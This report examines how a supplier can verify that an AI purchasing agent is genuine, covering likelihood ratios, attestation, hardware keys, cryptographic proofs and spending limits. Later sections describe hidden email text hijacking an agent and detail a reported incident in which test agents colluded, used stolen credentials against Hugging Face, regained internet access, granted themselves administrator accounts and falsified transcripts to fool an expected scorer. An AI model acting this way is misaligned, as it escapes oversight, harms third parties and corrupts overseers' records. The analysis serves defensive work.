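Suppose that one impostor in ten has done this. Of the 800 genuine requests in the earlier example, 71%, or about 570, pass all three checks. Of the 200 impostors, 20 control the agent, and 14 of those pass. Almost none of the other 180 do. A pass therefore raises the odds that a request is genuine from 4:1 to about 40:1, so the combined likelihood ratio is only about 10. The expected loss is nearly €1,000.

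More generally, if a share *h* of impostors controls the agent and the checks have a combined ratio of *L* against the rest, the ratio of a pass is

1 ÷ (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*L*).

This can never exceed 1/*h*, however good the checks are. With *h* at 10%, the credential alone gives a ratio of 9.2, and the other two checks raise it only to 10. Making takeovers rarer helps far more:

| Impostors who control the agent | Likelihood ratio of passing all three checks |
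|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 1% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 960 |

Criminals also choose their methods, so if these checks became common and stopped other kinds of attack, takeovers would make up a larger share of the remaining attempts. The ratio would then fall even though the checks hadn't changed.

A telephone call to the buyer is useful because it fails for different reasons. If a thief who controls the agent gets past the call one time in twenty, and the buyer always confirms genuine requests, the ratio rises from 10 to 200 and the expected loss drops to €50. Another memory test would add almost nothing, even one with a ratio of 1,000 against strangers.

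### Which impostor passes which check

| Impostor | Memory questions | Credential | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with public information only | Fails | Fails | Usually fails |
| Former contractor of the buyer with old records | Passes on old events, fails on recent ones | Fails, if the buyer cancelled its access | May pass by imitating old messages |
| Thief with the agent's credential and key | Fails | Passes until the credential expires or the issuer revokes it | Usually fails |
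| Operator of the same model | Fails | Fails | Passes a test of the model, usually fails one of the instructions |
| Someone who controls the agent's host | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Someone relaying messages to the genuine agent | Passes | Passes, unless the agent signs the supplier's name and the request | Passes |

The combination works well against the first four attackers, since each lacks something the checks require. Memory questions are most useful against the thief with a stolen key, who would get in if the supplier checked only credentials. The former contractor fails if the supplier asks about last month instead of last year. But attackers can pool what they have, and a former contractor who bought the stolen key would be hard to catch except by asking about a recent event.

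The relay has a cheap remedy in the signature. Nothing in the table stops the person who controls the host.

### Proving which program is talking

The supplier needs evidence that the program now sending messages is the buyer's agent, running as the buyer set it up. This is called binding, meaning technical proof that a credential, memory or signature belongs to the instance now communicating. Engineers have proposed several ways to provide it, which differ mainly in whom the supplier has to trust.

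#### Workload attestation

In workload attestation, a platform reports which program it is running, and an identity service compares the report with a description that the program's owner registered. If they match, the service issues a short-lived certificate, so the program needs no permanent secret that a thief could copy. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a set of open standards for this. According to Aembit, a company that sells identity software, a program called SPIRE issues and manages the identities. Microsoft's *Amazon Web Services Federation* describes how SPIRE can check a server in Amazon's cloud using an identity document for that server.

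AWS, Amazon's cloud business, was previewing its own version for agents in December 2026. AWS already let programs identify themselves to outside companies with signed tokens, but those tokens named a role or user, and several agents may share one role. The preview gives each agent a separate identity based on information from the service that runs it, according to Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents*. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind as AWS CEO Matt Garman outlines* (2026) reports that the company wants every agent and sub-agent to have its own identity. The new tokens last at most an hour, and the certificates last 12 hours unless an administrator sets a shorter period (林, 2026, *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證*).

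If the buyer ran its agent on AWS, such a certificate would show the supplier that AWS was running a program that matched the buyer's description. A thief who had copied the agent's files to his own server couldn't get the certificate. But a thief with administrator access to the buyer's AWS account could probably start a program that matched.

Agents on employees' laptops are harder to verify. In *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*, Steele (2026) points out that coding agents label themselves in environment variables, short pieces of text that other programs on the computer can read. Claude Code, for example, puts its session number there. The labels are useful because these agents generally don't try to hide, but another program could write the same text. Steele treats proving the label to a remote identity service as a separate problem.

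#### Keys that can't leave the machine

*Agent Authenticator*, a November 2026 proposal, puts a separate program between the agent and its keys. The keys stay in a security chip, with a different key for each company the agent deals with, and the agent has to ask the program for every signature.

The relay in the table above fails because each signature covers the address of the company at the other end. The software around the agent takes this address from the live connection, so an attacker can't change it by manipulating the model. If a thief posing as the supplier contacts the buyer's agent, the agent has no key for the thief's address and can't sign anything that the real supplier would accept.

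Each signature also includes a counter that must go up every time. The counter can expose a copied key, much as a new code for each session can expose a copied memory. If a thief and the genuine agent both sign with the number 401, the supplier sees the repeated number and revokes the key for both.

The chip prevents anyone from copying the key, but malicious software on the same machine can still request signatures made with it. The authenticator rejects requests from any program it didn't start, but this check is ordinary software, and the design assumes that the attacker isn't an administrator of the machine. The authenticator therefore reports one of four levels of protection, from AL0 (keys in ordinary software) to AL3 (protected hardware that isolates the agent's code as well as its keys). A laptop would typically reach AL2. The supplier could require AL3 for bank details without knowing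 anything about particular chips.

Even AL2 would stop a common kind of theft, in which malicious software copies credentials from a disk. *Agent Authenticator* cites a 2025 attack in which malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. If the keys had been in a chip, there would have been nothing on the disk to collect. This is a judgement rather than a test result, since nobody has fully built the design.

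#### Records of what the agent did

*VET Your Agent* makes the opposite assumption, that the host is the attacker. It mentions developers who impersonated their own agents for financial gain. In its scheme, an identity document lists the agent's model and tools and how to check each one. The document's hash is the agent's identifier.

Most agents use a model rented over the internet, so the proof has to cover an encrypted connection to another company. The host and an independent notary run this connection jointly, and neither can complete it alone. The notary can't read the messages, but at the end it signs a commitment to their contents. The host then shows the supplier the relevant part, and the supplier checks that the model returned those words, so a dishonest host can't change even one digit of an account number in the reply.

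The proof slows the agent down, especially in long conversations, because the host resends the whole conversation with each message. A call to Claude Haiku 4.5 took 1.8 seconds without a proof, 2.5 seconds with one, and 6.6 seconds by the 32nd message.

The supplier accepts a message if some valid run of the declared agent could have produced it and the proof is good. This leaves the host with considerable influence, because it can run the agent several times and choose which answer to forward, withhold an answer, or resend an old proof. A thief who controlled the host could also tell the agent to announce a new bank account, and the proof would correctly show that the declared agent had written the announcement.

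#### Proofs that a program ran

In *Binding Agent ID*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also try to prove who was operating the agent. They use a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which runs a program and produces a proof that this exact program turned its inputs into this output. Anyone can check the proof without running the program again or seeing its private inputs. The agent's identifier is registered on a blockchain and contains its owner's name and separate hashes of its program and configuration.

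Before the agent starts work, it proves that its configuration matches the registered one and that its operator's face matches the owner's. Each later step in the conversation produces a new proof that includes a check of the previous one, so nobody can swap the program halfway through or reorder the steps without breaking the chain of proofs.

The face check is weaker than it sounds. A neural network turns each face into a list of 128 numbers, and the proof shows that two such lists, *v* and *w*, satisfy

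(*v* · *w*) ÷ (‖*v*‖ ‖*w*‖) ≥ τ,

where τ is the pass mark. The formula doesn't require *v* to have come from a camera a moment ago. Two identical lists have a similarity of 1, so somebody who controlled the machine and could read the stored list might reuse it. The supplier still has to trust the machine to have seen a live face.

In tests on a laptop, producing a proof took 15 to 40 seconds, and checking one took less than a tenth of a second. The first reply needs three proofs, which take nearly a minute and a half in total to produce. That delay is tolerable for a change of bank account but too long for negotiating the price of boxes.

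The language model itself runs outside the proof, on its provider's computers, because proving its computation would take too long. *VET Your Agent* illustrates this by comparing its own method with a cryptographic proof that takes about 15 seconds for a neural network of 61,000 parameters. Commercial language models have billions of parameters.

#### Protected hardware

A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that shields a running program from the machine's owner and signs a statement identifying the program it loaded. *VET Your Agent* considers it well suited to agents that run an open model locally, and reports that recent graphics processors can provide one even for very capable models. If the buyer rents its model, the model's provider would have to install the hardware and pass on the signed statements. The hardware lets the supplier rely less on the host, but the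 supplier must then rely on the chip maker, and researchers have extracted secret keys from such hardware.

The costs below come from the papers and news reports just described, and those for protected hardware from *VET Your Agent*.

| Method | What a valid proof shows | What the supplier must still trust | Reported cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload attestation | The platform is running a program that matches its registered description | The cloud provider and the buyer's administrators | AWS's preview is free | SPIFFE is in use, AWS's version is in preview |
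| Hardware-held key | A key on one particular machine signed this request | The chip maker, the identity provider and the machine's administrators | Not measured | Design only |
| Execution trace | The declared model and tools produced this message | The notary and the model's provider | 15–80% slower at first, about 2–8 times slower by message 32 | Demonstration trading agent |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The registered program ran with the registered configuration | The machine that captures the face, and the model's provider | 15–40 seconds for each proof | Prototype on a laptop and a test blockchain |
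| Protected hardware | This program ran unaltered | The chip maker | Up to about 30% slower for a local model | On sale, with some experimental use for agents |

If one of these methods reduced takeovers from 10% of impostors to 1%, the ratio for passing all three checks would rise from 10 to 100. The supplier could not get as large an improvement from any number of extra memory questions. The method would not help if hostile text redirected the genuine agent after a successful check, because the right program would still be running on the right machine.

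### How much evidence to ask for

Most of the agent's requests don't justify a telephone call. A call is worth making if it costs less than the expected loss from fraud. Suppose that a call takes €15 of staff time and catches every impostor. If the odds that a request is genuine are 4 to 1, one request in five is fraudulent, so the supplier should call whenever more than €75 is at stake. If passing the three checks has raised the odds to 40 to 1, the threshold rises to €615. The checks are therefore useful mainly because they save calls about medium-sized requests. A €40,000 rebate is still far above the threshold, so the supplier should call about it even if the agent passes all three checks.

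The odds for routine requests are probably better to begin with, because a thief gains little by moving a delivery. A reasonable policy for the supplier might look like this, again with invented amounts:

| Request | Possible loss | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asking whether a box is in stock | None | None |
| Moving a delivery | €50 | A valid signature from the usual key |
| An unusually large order on credit | €5,000 | A fresh credential that covers the amount, and a call if anything about the order looks odd |
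| A new bank account | €40,000 | A fresh credential that permits the change, and confirmation through a separate channel |

"Fresh" means that the supplier repeats the credential check at that moment, instead of relying on this morning's login. For the separate channel, the supplier calls the purchasing or finance manager on a known number. The supplier keeps the old account on file until the manager confirms the change.

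Companies already sell tools for this stepped checking. Biometric Update reports that the fraud prevention company Seon identifies 17 named agents and combines this with device, internet address and behaviour data. Businesses can then approve low-risk requests and ask for more proof before approving others. Another company, Shufti, combines revocable credentials with behavioural measurements and a trust score. Such a score is misleading if it is calculated as though the checks were independent.

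*Agent Authenticator* would replace the telephone call with an approval on the manager's own phone. The phone would show a summary of the exact request and sign only that request, so a thief couldn't reuse the approval for another account number. The supplier could check the signature directly. Nobody has tested whether managers would read the summary carefully or develop consent fatigue.

A single approval at the start isn't a substitute. AWS's IAM Credential Broker, which gives agents access to outside services, asks the user for approval once and then renews the agent's access in the background (@IT, *アプリごとの「OAuth再実装」は不要に AWSが外部認証を統合する新機能「AWS IAM Credential Broker」が登場*, 2026). That makes sense for an agent that reads sales figures all night. If the buyer had set up payment changes this way, a thief who took over the agent in June could use the approval that the manager gave in January.

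### Checking again during the conversation

A successful check applies only to the moment it took place. The supplier can repeat the check every hour, or whenever the agent asks for something important, and can subscribe to alerts to learn immediately when a credential is revoked. In *Agent Authenticator*, the software that holds the keys also sends signed messages at regular intervals, so an interruption leaves a gap in the record.

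Repeated passes are much weaker evidence than they appear. A thief who controls the host will pass every hourly check, so twelve passes with a ratio of 10 each do not give a combined ratio of 10¹². The second pass mainly rules out a change since the first, such as a stolen session or a revoked key.

False alarms accumulate over many messages, as they do when a behavioural profile includes more measurements. If a behaviour check wrongly flags 1% of genuine messages, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 independent messages is about 63%. A supplier that cut off the agent at each alarm would probably do so every month. It would be better to delay only the riskier requests until somebody has checked the alarm.

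### When both sides are agents

The buyer's agent and the supplier have equal reason to check each other. In an example from Lin and colleagues, an agent buying laptops has to find the merchant through a directory it can trust, and then it and the merchant's agent have to verify each other before any payment. Otherwise the buyer's agent might pay a fake merchant, or reveal details of past dealings to someone pretending to run a check.

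The two agents should exchange credentials before asking each other memory questions. An agent can sign the other's random number without revealing any secrets, but every answer to a memory question reveals some information. The agents can then take turns answering, so that neither has to reveal its whole history before it has learnt anything about the other.

Checking in both directions also multiplies the failures. If each side requires the other to pass all three checks, and each genuine agent does so 71% of the time, both succeed only

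0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 50%

of the time. Half of all conversations between two genuine agents would break down before anybody ordered a box.

### The cost of turning away the genuine agent

At the invented pass rates, a supplier that requires all three checks rejects 29% of genuine agents. It can reject far fewer by considering which check an agent failed.

| Result | Likelihood ratio against ordinary impostors | Likelihood ratio if 10% of impostors control the agent |
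|---|---|---|
| Passes all three | 25,000 | 10 |
| Fails only behaviour | 1,190 | 9.9 |
| Fails only the memory questions | 51 | 8.5 |
| Fails only the credential | 2.5 | 2.2 |

An agent that passes the shared-history and credential checks but fails the behavioural check is almost as likely to be genuine as one that passes all three. If the supplier made a telephone call whenever an agent failed on behaviour, it would make calls about 18% of genuine agents. It would catch about as many thieves by calling about a random 18% of the agents that pass the other two checks. A missing credential is much more serious. If the supplier accepts agents that pass the credential check and at least one of the others, it accepts 97% of genuine agents.

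Genuine agents' failures are correlated too. If they were independent, the buyer's agent would fail all three checks about once in 5,000 requests. But if the buyer moves it to a new machine with a new model and the memory doesn't transfer properly, the agent may fail all three at once. The key may have stayed in the old machine's chip, the style has changed, and the memory of the wet pallet is lost. Because these failures share one cause, the supplier would be wrong to treat them as three separate signs of fraud.

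The cost of a wrong rejection depends on what the supplier does next. If the supplier telephones the buyer, the rejection costs €15. If the supplier refuses all the agent's orders until Monday, a food company may run out of boxes and stop a production line. So a failed check should lead to another way of proving the claim.

Any alternative offered to an agent that fails a check has to be at least as strong as the check it replaces. If an agent without a valid credential could get in by answering three questions about old deliveries, a thief who had the old emails would fail the credential check on purpose and use them to answer the questions.

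## Does knowing which agent it is show that it will act as it should?

Even if all the supplier's checks are correct and the message comes from the buyer's purchasing agent, the supplier still doesn't know whether the agent is doing what the buyer wants. Otsuka and colleagues argue that no current mechanism can establish this. Their point that certificates authenticate the container and not the content applies equally to tokens and signed agent cards. The content is the model's weights, its instructions and the intent behind its next action, and some of that can change a moment after the check.

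That argument is about credentials, and the other kinds of evidence reveal more about the agent itself. A behavioural test can show which model is running and, with enough conversations, give some evidence of its instructions. Shared history shows what the agent did in the past. But neither reveals the agent's current intent, because hidden text in a recent email may have changed what it is trying to do without changing its model, memory or style. The supplier can't read a human clerk's intentions either, but text in a document doesn't usually make a clerk start working for a thief.

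### How the right agent goes wrong

A permission check stops a hijacked agent that asks for something the buyer never allowed, such as a new bank account. It doesn't stop a thief who stays within the agent's limits. The agent is allowed to place orders of up to €20,000, so hidden text could make it order €18,000 worth of boxes to a warehouse the thief has rented. Repeating the identity check wouldn't help, because the agent placing the order would still be the buyer's.

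A caller can also get an agent to misuse its privileges without changing the agent's goals. Security researchers call such an agent a confused deputy. It uses its access on behalf of a caller who lacks that access. Suppose a haulier asks the buyer's agent to confirm the price of a pallet of boxes. Trying to be helpful, the agent logs in to the supplier's portal and sends the haulier the whole price list. The portal has dealt with the right agent, and that agent had permission to see the prices. To catch the misuse, the portal would need to know whose request the agent was carrying out. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the Model Context Protocol, which many agents use to connect to tools, doesn't link a tool call to the request that justified it. It also has no separate check for each tool, so an agent that has authenticated to a server can use every tool on it.

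An update can change how an agent behaves while its standing with other companies stays the same. *The Digital Identity Risk Universe* (2026), a draft from the Kantara Initiative, calls this risk "identity drift". It notes that changes to an agent's model, memory, tools or access rights may alter how much trust it deserves, or even which agent it is. It also distinguishes the company that provides the model from the one that builds the agent and the one that runs it. Any of the three could change the purchasing agent, and the supplier may have dealings with only one of them.

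Otsuka and colleagues describe a proposal to put a hash of the model's parameters and the software version into the agent's identity document. Any modification would then invalidate the identity, so nobody could update the agent unnoticed. But a harmless update would invalidate it too, and the hash can't show whether an update made the agent better or worse. It seems more practical for the supplier to keep the agent's identity after an announced update and lower its limits for a few weeks.

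An agent can also exceed its authority without any attacker or misleading caller. The best-documented case happened at OpenAI in July 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent must use a particular security flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these are probably impossible. The agents ran in isolated environments meant to keep them off the internet. But they installed software from a shared internal package store, and some worked out that they could leave each other notes there.

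METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in this way. The agents believed an automated scorer would check how they had obtained their flags, and they wanted to fool it. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

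One agent found 14 working credentials of Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them for the other agents. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used credentials like these, along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to run their own commands there, and they downloaded four private code repositories. METR found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined in because they thought the research would be useful and were inclined to help their peers.

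An identity check at OpenAI would have found nothing wrong, because OpenAI had started these agents on its own systems and given them credentials for the package store. At Hugging Face, the same agents were impostors because they used other people's credentials. Biometric Update reports that John Fiske, chair of Kantara's risk group, cites the incident when he warns about agents that pose as human users.

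### What identification contributed

Withdrawing access helped to end the attack. Hugging Face revoked and replaced the stolen credentials, and the transcripts that METR examined support Hugging Face's account that it cut the agents off on 13 July.

Finding out who was responsible took another week. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the attack to an autonomous agent system but says the model behind it was unknown. Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 events, but even from this large sample of behaviour it could identify only the kind of attacker. On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

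OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July, when it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies identified the agents from traces the agents had left, rather than from any identity they presented.

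If the agents' traffic had carried OpenAI's signature, Hugging Face might have called OpenAI on the first day. But the agents left OpenAI's network by a route that OpenAI didn't know about, and they passed some requests through other companies' services, so a signature might well not have reached Hugging Face. Separate credentials for each agent would have been more useful inside OpenAI, because many agents had used the same credential for the package store and it couldn't show which of them had done what.

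Revocation worked less well at OpenAI than at Hugging Face. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of the package store, so it shut the store down and revoked the agents' credentials. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another flaw and regained internet access. On 19 July agents running on a different model recovered a signing key from material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to issue themselves administrator credentials, and revoking credentials one by one doesn't stop an attacker who can issue new ones.

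The agents found 14 credentials that worked for anyone who had a copy. Tying the credentials to a private key could have closed one of the routes into Hugging Face, because a copy alone would not have worked. But the agents would probably have kept looking for another way in, as they had at OpenAI.

Monitoring what the agents were doing had a better chance of preventing the attack. OpenAI estimates that the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is the company's own estimate, made in hindsight, and somebody still has to act on the alert. A monitoring tool had already raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call advised against stopping the test.

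### Does a good record predict good conduct?

The purchasing agent has behaved well for six months, and that should count for something. Suppose that it has claimed refunds for 100 damaged deliveries, and that the supplier inspected all of them and found every claim honest. If an agent invented 5% of its claims at random, the probability that it would get through 100 inspections is

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%.

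An honest agent would always pass, so it is about 170 times as likely to produce this clean record as an agent that cheats this often.

This works as long as the next claim resembles the earlier ones. If all 100 claims were for less than €500, an agent that cheats only when more than €10,000 is at stake would have the same record as an honest one. The likelihood ratio between the two is 1, and another hundred small claims wouldn't change it. The agent may be deliberately waiting for a large claim, or it may never have met the situation in which it goes wrong.

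The agents at OpenAI went wrong mostly on tasks that no model had solved, which made up only 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that the longer it let agents work, the more likely they were to take part in the message board. A good record on solvable tasks would have given little warning of this behaviour. For a purchasing agent, the equivalent of an unsolved task might be an instruction to get boxes by Friday at a price no supplier will accept.

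An agent's behaviour can also depend on which other agents it has been in contact with. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so the 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of them. But METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of those joined in. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the version of METR's findings posted for public discussion, quotes an agent that judged the activity malicious and decided not to take part.

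The same model can behave very differently under different instructions. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model breaks into infrastructure outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model had the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's commercial products. So the incident doesn't show that a commercial agent using one of these models would behave as badly. It also follows that a purchasing agent's good record is weak evidence of how the same model will behave after the buyer has rewritten its instructions. Further training can also change behaviour. OpenAI found that agents probed systems outside their task more and more often over one training run.

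#### When the agent knows that somebody is watching

A record is also weaker evidence if the agent can tell when somebody is checking its work. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test evaluation awareness. Suppose that the agent that invents 5% of its claims can recognise nine inspections out of ten in advance, and is honest on those occasions. Each inspection then has only a 0.5% chance of catching it, and the probability that it gets through 100 of them is

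0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 61%.

The likelihood ratio of a clean record drops from 170 to about 1.7.

The agents at OpenAI planned for an observer. They concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would read their transcripts, although OpenAI had set up no such check. At least 20% of the agents whose transcripts METR examined were interested in tampering with those transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified entries. In one transcript, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST". METR saw only small-scale tests of this kind, but can't rule out that it missed better forgeries.

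OpenAI reports that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors, which is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts that METR describes. The supplier can judge the agent on the supplier's own files instead of logs that the agent could have edited.

This evidence comes from a hacking test that OpenAI ran with its usual safeguards reduced, so we can't infer from it how often a purchasing agent would notice an inspection. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether an agent would have behaved even worse in different circumstances. METR's own inquiry did not cover this question. Its researchers had six days at OpenAI and had to use AI agents to analyse most of the transcripts, though they describe those agents as often unreliable.

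The supplier can make its inspections harder to recognise by choosing deliveries at random after the agent has submitted its claims. It can't easily disguise tests involving large sums, because a fully realistic test of how the agent handles a €40,000 payment would require a real payment of that size.

### Why identity still matters

The supplier can set limits for a particular agent only if it can recognise that agent. These limits work well if the supplier's own software enforces them and the agent can't get anyone else's credentials. But the agents at OpenAI started with permission to install software packages and ended up with administrator access in another company's systems. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, therefore overstates the case when it argues that a hijacked agent can damage only what its identity can reach.

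The limits should cover totals as well as single orders. An agent limited to €20,000 per order could still spend €200,000 in one morning by placing ten orders. If the limit were €20,000 a day and a buyer reviewed the orders every evening, a hijacker could get at most €20,000 worth of boxes before the buyer had a chance to notice.

Identification also gives the victim somebody to hold responsible. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) asks why OpenAI isn't facing charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against hacking. He compares the incident to the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the internet in 1988. Hugging Face had already reported the attack to law enforcement by 16 July, but nobody could have asked Schneier's question until OpenAI's involvement was known.

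Knowing who runs an agent doesn't settle who pays for its mistakes. In April 2026 Otsuka and colleagues found that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents, and that the EU's AI Act doesn't assign responsibility when an agent acts outside its mandate. The supplier and the buyer can agree in their contract, for example, that the buyer pays for whatever its agent orders until it reports a problem. The supplier could rely on that clause only if it could prove that the buyer's agent placed the order.

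The supplier can also block an agent it can recognise. If the purchasing agent started inventing damage claims, the supplier could block it and keep taking orders from the buyer's staff. For this, the agent needs its own credential, and it helps if somebody is clearly in charge of it. Otsuka and colleagues cite an industry group that wants organisations to keep a register naming an owner for every identity they issue. An account without an owner would then be a warning sign. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created for themselves.
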